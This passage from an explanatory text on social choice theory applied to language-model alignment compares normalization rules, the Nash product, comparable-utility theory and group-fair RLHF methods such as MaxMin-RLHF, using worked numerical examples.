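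### How unavailable responses affect the choice

If we remove D from the list and recalculate the standard deviations, Ana's preference for A is worth 2.12 and Ben's preference for B is worth 2.00, so A wins instead of B. The result under equal ranges is just as easy to change. If Ana's utility for D falls to −0.25, her range grows to 1.25 and her preference for A is worth 0.8, less than Ben's 0.9, so B wins instead of A. In both cases the winner changes even though D was not available and neither person has changed their mind about A or B.

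Both rules therefore violate Arrow's independence condition, under which the ranking of A and B may depend only on what people think of A and B. People can also gain by lying under either rule. Under variance normalization, Ana can say that she values C and D at 0.5 each, which lowers her standard deviation to 0.35 and raises her preference for A to 2.83, above Ben's 2.22. She risks nothing by lying, because she can't get C or D. According to the forum post *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, no normalization that respects unanimous preferences is immune to lying or independent of other options, unless it makes someone a dictator.

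Dhillon and Mertens saw an advantage in giving up Arrow's independence condition. Relative utilitarianism meets his other conditions and uses only each person's own cardinal utilities, which they took as proof that social choice doesn't require comparisons between people.

Baccelli (2022), in *Interpersonal Comparisons of What?*, disagrees, arguing that giving up independence is one way to compare people. However we rescale Ben's utilities, the step from A to B covers 90% of the distance between his worst and best responses. For Ana, the step from B to A covers 100%. We can compare these percentages without a common unit, as relative utilitarianism does. The independence condition rules this out because Ben's percentage depends on C. Arrow acknowledged in the 1960s that irrelevant alternatives could be useful for comparing people.

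Baccelli extends the argument to the Borda count, which compares how many options each person ranks between two others. Those counts can be compared between people, although they don't measure welfare. His argument doesn't settle whether independence is a good condition or whether percentages of a range are the right thing to compare.

A developer might try to avoid the problem by normalizing over only the available responses. If only A and B were available, both rules would give Ana's and Ben's preferences the same size, so A and B would tie. With more people, each would in effect have one vote, which brings back the cycles of majority voting. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues prove that every statistical normalization over the available options can produce such cycles. They recommend normalizing over all the choices a person might face, which also allows some choices to matter more than others.

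For a language model, putting people on one scale means dividing each person's utilities by a single number, specific to that person, across all prompts. Using a separate divisor for each prompt, as GRPO does, would hide how much more some prompts matter to a person than others. The developer must then decide which prompts and responses to include when calculating each person's divisor, and that choice affects how much each person counts.

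Developers who combine several reward signals must also decide how to put them on one scale. *Quark Medical Alignment* (2026) describes a method that estimates each signal's mean and standard deviation before reinforcement learning begins, using the starting model's responses to a fixed set of prompts. The scale then stays the same as the policy changes. This is meant to keep training stable, and it does not show that one standard deviation of accuracy matters as much as one standard deviation of any other signal.

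### Multiplying instead of adding

The Nash product, named after the mathematician John Nash, needs no common unit. It ranks options by

$$\prod_i \big(u_i(y) - d_i\big)$$

where $d_i$ is a zero point for person $i$, such as their utility if they get no response at all. Multiplying all of Ben's utilities by 10, including his zero point, multiplies every product by 10 and leaves the ranking unchanged.

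The zero points can change which response wins, though. If having no response is worth −1 to both Ana and Ben, A gets $2 \times 1 = 2$ and B gets $1 \times 1.9 = 1.9$, so A wins. If it is still worth −1 to Ana but −0.5 to Ben, A gets $2 \times 0.5 = 1$ and B gets $1 \times 1.4 = 1.4$, so B wins.

Maximizing the product also favors compromise. Suppose each person's zero is set at the worse of the two available responses, and the policy can mix them. Always giving A leaves Ben with a utility of zero, and always giving B does the same to Ana, so the product is zero in both cases. The policy with the highest product gives each response half the time, and this would still be true if Ben valued B at 90 instead of 0.9. Maximizing the sum of utilities would instead mean giving one response every time, unless the totals were tied.

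The drawback of independence from units is that equal percentage gains count equally, however small the amounts. An increase from 0.01 to 0.02 for one person makes up for a fall from 10 to 5 for another, which is hard to accept if the numbers have a common unit.

Baccelli points out that if people's utilities are positive and have fixed zero points, ratios such as "twice as good" are comparable between people. Rules like the Nash product then satisfy all of Arrow's other conditions, including independence. But if the zero is each person's worst available option, adding a bad option can change the ranking of the others.

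Fixed zero points are easier to justify in some applications than in others. *Invariant Price of Anarchy* (Shilov, He and colleagues, 2025) studies road tolls, setting each traveler's zero at the cost at which they would rather stay home and measuring their savings relative to that cost. If travelers' units and zeros are not comparable, the Nash product of these savings is the right measure. If the savings have a common unit, the planner can also add them up or prioritize the traveler with the smallest saving. In a case study of Zurich, the same tolls could look more or less efficient depending on which comparisons the planner accepted.

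### A good that raises everyone's utility equally

One could also base the scale on something outside people's utilities, rather than calculate it from the utilities themselves. Caradonna and Raines (2026) build a theory on this idea in *Interpersonally Comparable Utility*, starting from utility that is linear in money. Suppose that one more dollar raises Ana's and Ben's utilities by 1 each, no matter what they already have. A utility difference of 5 then equals the value of five more dollars for both of them.

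The good doesn't have to be money, or even a physical thing. It can be any family of changes $\varphi_t$, where $\varphi_t(x)$ is the situation $x$ with $t$ units of the good added. Adding 2 units and then 3 must have the same result as adding 5. People's utilities are comparable if one such good satisfies

$$u_i(\varphi_t(x)) = u_i(x) + t$$

for every person $i$, every situation $x$ and every feasible amount $t$. For example, if everyone's utility is the logarithm of their consumption, the good can be a proportional increase in consumption, because 1% more always adds the same amount.

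Utilities measured in such a good satisfy unit comparability. Caradonna and Raines prove that d'Aspremont and Gevers's case for adding up utilities still holds when utilities are measured this way. The earlier theorem assumed a common unit, which the good now provides.

The theory applies when situations can vary continuously in at least two dimensions, and when utilities are smooth and always respond to some small change. A list of four responses doesn't meet these conditions, but the set of policies that assign probabilities to those responses does. For Ana and Ben, one possible good is probability moved from D to C, measured in percentage points. Moving one point raises Ana's expected utility by 0.01 and Ben's by 0.001. Ana's preference for A is therefore worth 100 points and Ben's preference for B is worth 900, so B wins.

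Another possible unit is one percentage point of probability moved to C, half from A and half from D. This raises Ana's expected utility by 0.005 and Ben's by 0.0055. Her preference for A is worth 200 units and his preference for B about 164, so A wins. Both units are valid, and the theory doesn't determine which to use. If policies could use only A and B, no such unit would exist, because every change that helped Ana would hurt Ben.

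Caradonna and Raines show that well-known rules differ only in their choice of unit. They consider lotteries over sums of money, where everyone prefers more to less:

| One more unit of the good | Resulting rule |
|---|---|
| Move a fixed amount of probability in a fixed direction | Harsanyi's weighted sum |
| Move a fixed amount of probability from the lowest prize to the highest | Relative utilitarianism |
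| Raise the probability of every prize except the lowest by a fixed percentage | Nash product |

The last row follows because, if everyone's utility for the lowest prize is zero, raising all other probabilities by 1% raises everyone's expected utility by 1%. This adds the same amount to the logarithm of each person's utility, and adding the logarithms ranks options the same way as multiplying the utilities. When people's preferences are varied enough, every rule that adds up comparable utilities is one of these three or a combination of them.

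This result also bears on Sen and Weymark's objection to Harsanyi that welfare might be, say, the square root of the utilities that describe choices among lotteries. With sufficiently varied preferences, those square roots have no common unit. But the objection was about welfare, and Caradonna and Raines say they make no claim about what people feel. Even if Ben got three times as much happiness from a dollar as Ana, their utilities in dollars would still be comparable. A planner can use the theory to determine when it is consistent to treat people's utilities as having one unit.

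Even money measures can fail this test. Economists often measure welfare by how much a person would have to spend, at fixed reference prices, to be as well off as they are now. In an example from Caradonna and Raines with three households and two goods, a planner can collect the same revenue by raising the price of either good. The sum of the money measures falls by 1.55 if the planner raises the first price and by 1.31 if they raise the second, so by this measure the planner should raise the second.

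But these money measures have no common unit. Their logarithms do, because a 1% increase in everything a household consumes raises its logarithm by the same amount, whichever household it is. The sum of the logarithms falls by 0.65 when the first price rises and by 0.88 when the second does, which reverses the decision. The household that buys mostly the first good has twice the income of the others, and the money measures give it 2.5 to 3 times their weight. Treating a 1% loss as equally bad for rich and poor is also a choice of unit.

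### Training one model for several groups

The same differences between rules matter when a developer learns a separate reward function for each group of users and then trains one policy for all of them. Here is what each rule requires:

| Training rule | What it requires | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Maximize the average of the groups' rewards | A common unit | Who is worse off |
| Put the worst-off group first | Comparable levels | How much other groups lose |
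| Maximize the Nash product | A zero point for each group | Whether percentage gains are large or small |
| Follow majorities between pairs of responses | Neither units nor levels | Strength of preference |

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, put the worst-off group first. If nobody knows which group each rater belongs to, their method starts with several reward models and assigns each rater to the one that best predicts that rater's labels. It retrains each model on its own raters' labels and repeats both steps until the groups settle. During policy training, it finds the group with the lowest average reward at each step and improves the policy for that group. The objective is

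$$\max_\pi \min_u \; \mathbb{E}\,[r_u(x,y)] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

where $r_u$ is the reward function of group $u$.

This rule requires reward levels that can be compared between groups, and preference labels don't provide them. Suppose the majority's average reward is 5 under one policy and 3 under another, and the minority's is 1 and 2. The minority is worse off under both policies, so the rule picks the second. Adding 5 to all the minority's rewards changes none of the predicted labels, but it raises the minority's averages to 6 and 7. The majority is now worse off under both policies, so the rule picks the first.

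In a small experiment, Chakraborty and colleagues trained GPT-2 to continue movie reviews. Of the simulated raters, 80% wanted positive reviews and the rest wanted short ones. Training with a single reward model produced positive but long reviews, while MaxMin-RLHF produced reviews that were both positive and short. Pooling preferences can therefore leave a minority's preference unmet even when it hardly conflicts with the majority's.

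A larger experiment used Tulu2-7B, an open language model, and GPT-4 in the role of the raters. As the majority grew from half of the raters to ten times the size of the minority, a single reward model's accuracy on the minority's preferences fell from 70% to 42%. The next table shows how often GPT-4 preferred the trained policy to the original model, judging by each group's preferences:

| Pair of groups | MaxMin-RLHF | One reward model, equal groups | One reward model, ten to one |
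|---|---|---|---|
| First | 57.5% and 60.0% | 56.0% and 52.0% | 55.1% and 45.1% |
| Second | 54.5% and 56.0% | 53.7% and 54.0% | 54.0% and 46.0% |
| Third | 57.8% and 55.6% | 55.9% and 52.6% | 56.0% and 45.0% |

The second percentage in each cell is for the group that became the minority. MaxMin-RLHF appears to have learned its reward functions from equally large groups, so the fairest comparison is with the middle column, where the gains range from about 1 to 8 percentage points. With only 50 test prompts, even an 8-point gain could be due to chance. The drop in the last column is larger than these gains and appears in all three pairs, so the results are stronger evidence that pooling neglects minorities than that MaxMin-RLHF fixes this.

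*MPO* (2025) explains that the worst-off rule is closely related to the average because it maximizes a weighted average, always using the weights least favorable to the policy. These weights depend on the groups' reward levels, and therefore on where each group's zero happens to be, so the developer doesn't set them directly.

Zhong, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Pluralistic Alignment*, analyze average, worst-off and Nash objectives when the developer knows who gave each label. In one of their examples, half the population values responses A, B and C at 1, 0.5 and 0, and the other half values them at 0, 0.5 and 1. Pooled labels show only ties. With separate reward functions, the worst-off rule and the Nash product both pick B, which gives everyone 0.5. The average can't separate the three responses, because each has a total of 1. (Tossing a coin between A and C would also give each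 group 0.5 on average, but this part of the analysis excludes random policies.)

Zhong and colleagues add a constant to every reward to keep them all positive for the Nash product. They note that the constant doesn't affect the labels but can change which policy is best. Suppose one policy gives two groups rewards of 5 and 0.5, and another gives them 2 and 2. The products are 2.5 and 4, so the even policy wins. Adding 5 to every reward changes the products to 55 and 49, so the uneven policy wins. As the constant grows, the Nash product ranks policies more and more like the plain sum.

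Zhong and colleagues also offer a method, based on maximal lotteries, for preferences that don't fit any reward function. It avoids assumptions about units and levels, but someone still has to decide who counts as a party. If the developer splits one group into two parties with the same preferences, that group gets twice the influence.

A developer must also decide whether to apply a fairness rule to each prompt or to the policy as a whole. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) gives an example with two prompts, each asking which of two people should get a good. Someone who wants each person to get one of the goods has no preference about either prompt on its own, so no number of labels on single prompts can reveal this wish. A worst-off rule applied to averages over both prompts would select the equal division if the developer knew how much each recipient valued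 the goods.

### Separate models for separate users

If the assistant can give Ana response A and Ben response B, the developer doesn't have to compare Ana's preferences with Ben's. Such personalization works well for features such as length and tone, where a response mostly affects the user who receives it.

However, it requires enough data about each user. Zhong and colleagues show how data from some users can help in learning the reward functions of others, although they apply the result to a single shared policy. If everyone's reward function is a different weighting of the same few features, all users' labels help to find those features. In their bound on the squared error, the term for finding the features is inversely proportional to the number of users. The remaining term, for learning each user's own weights, is small when there are few features.

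With a limited labeling budget, the developer must again compare people, because collecting labels to improve Ana's model leaves fewer to collect from Ben. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026) treats this as a welfare problem in which the developer chooses whose feedback to collect and can weight some groups more than others. The paper proves that, under certain conditions, these weights stop affecting the choice once the rule gives enough priority to the worst-off. The choice then depends on how the developer measures each group's level of welfare.

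Giving each user a separate model also leaves the trade-offs between that user's own prompts in place, and some behavior has to be shared. If Ana wants a one-paragraph summary of their meeting and Ben wants a full page, a single summary can't satisfy both. New users need a default model until they give feedback. Some responses affect people other than the user. If Ana wants help writing an anonymous message to frighten Ben, a model that follows only her preferences will ignore Ben, who has the most at stake. The developer has to set one rule for such requests, and it will put either Ben's safety or Ana's wishes first.
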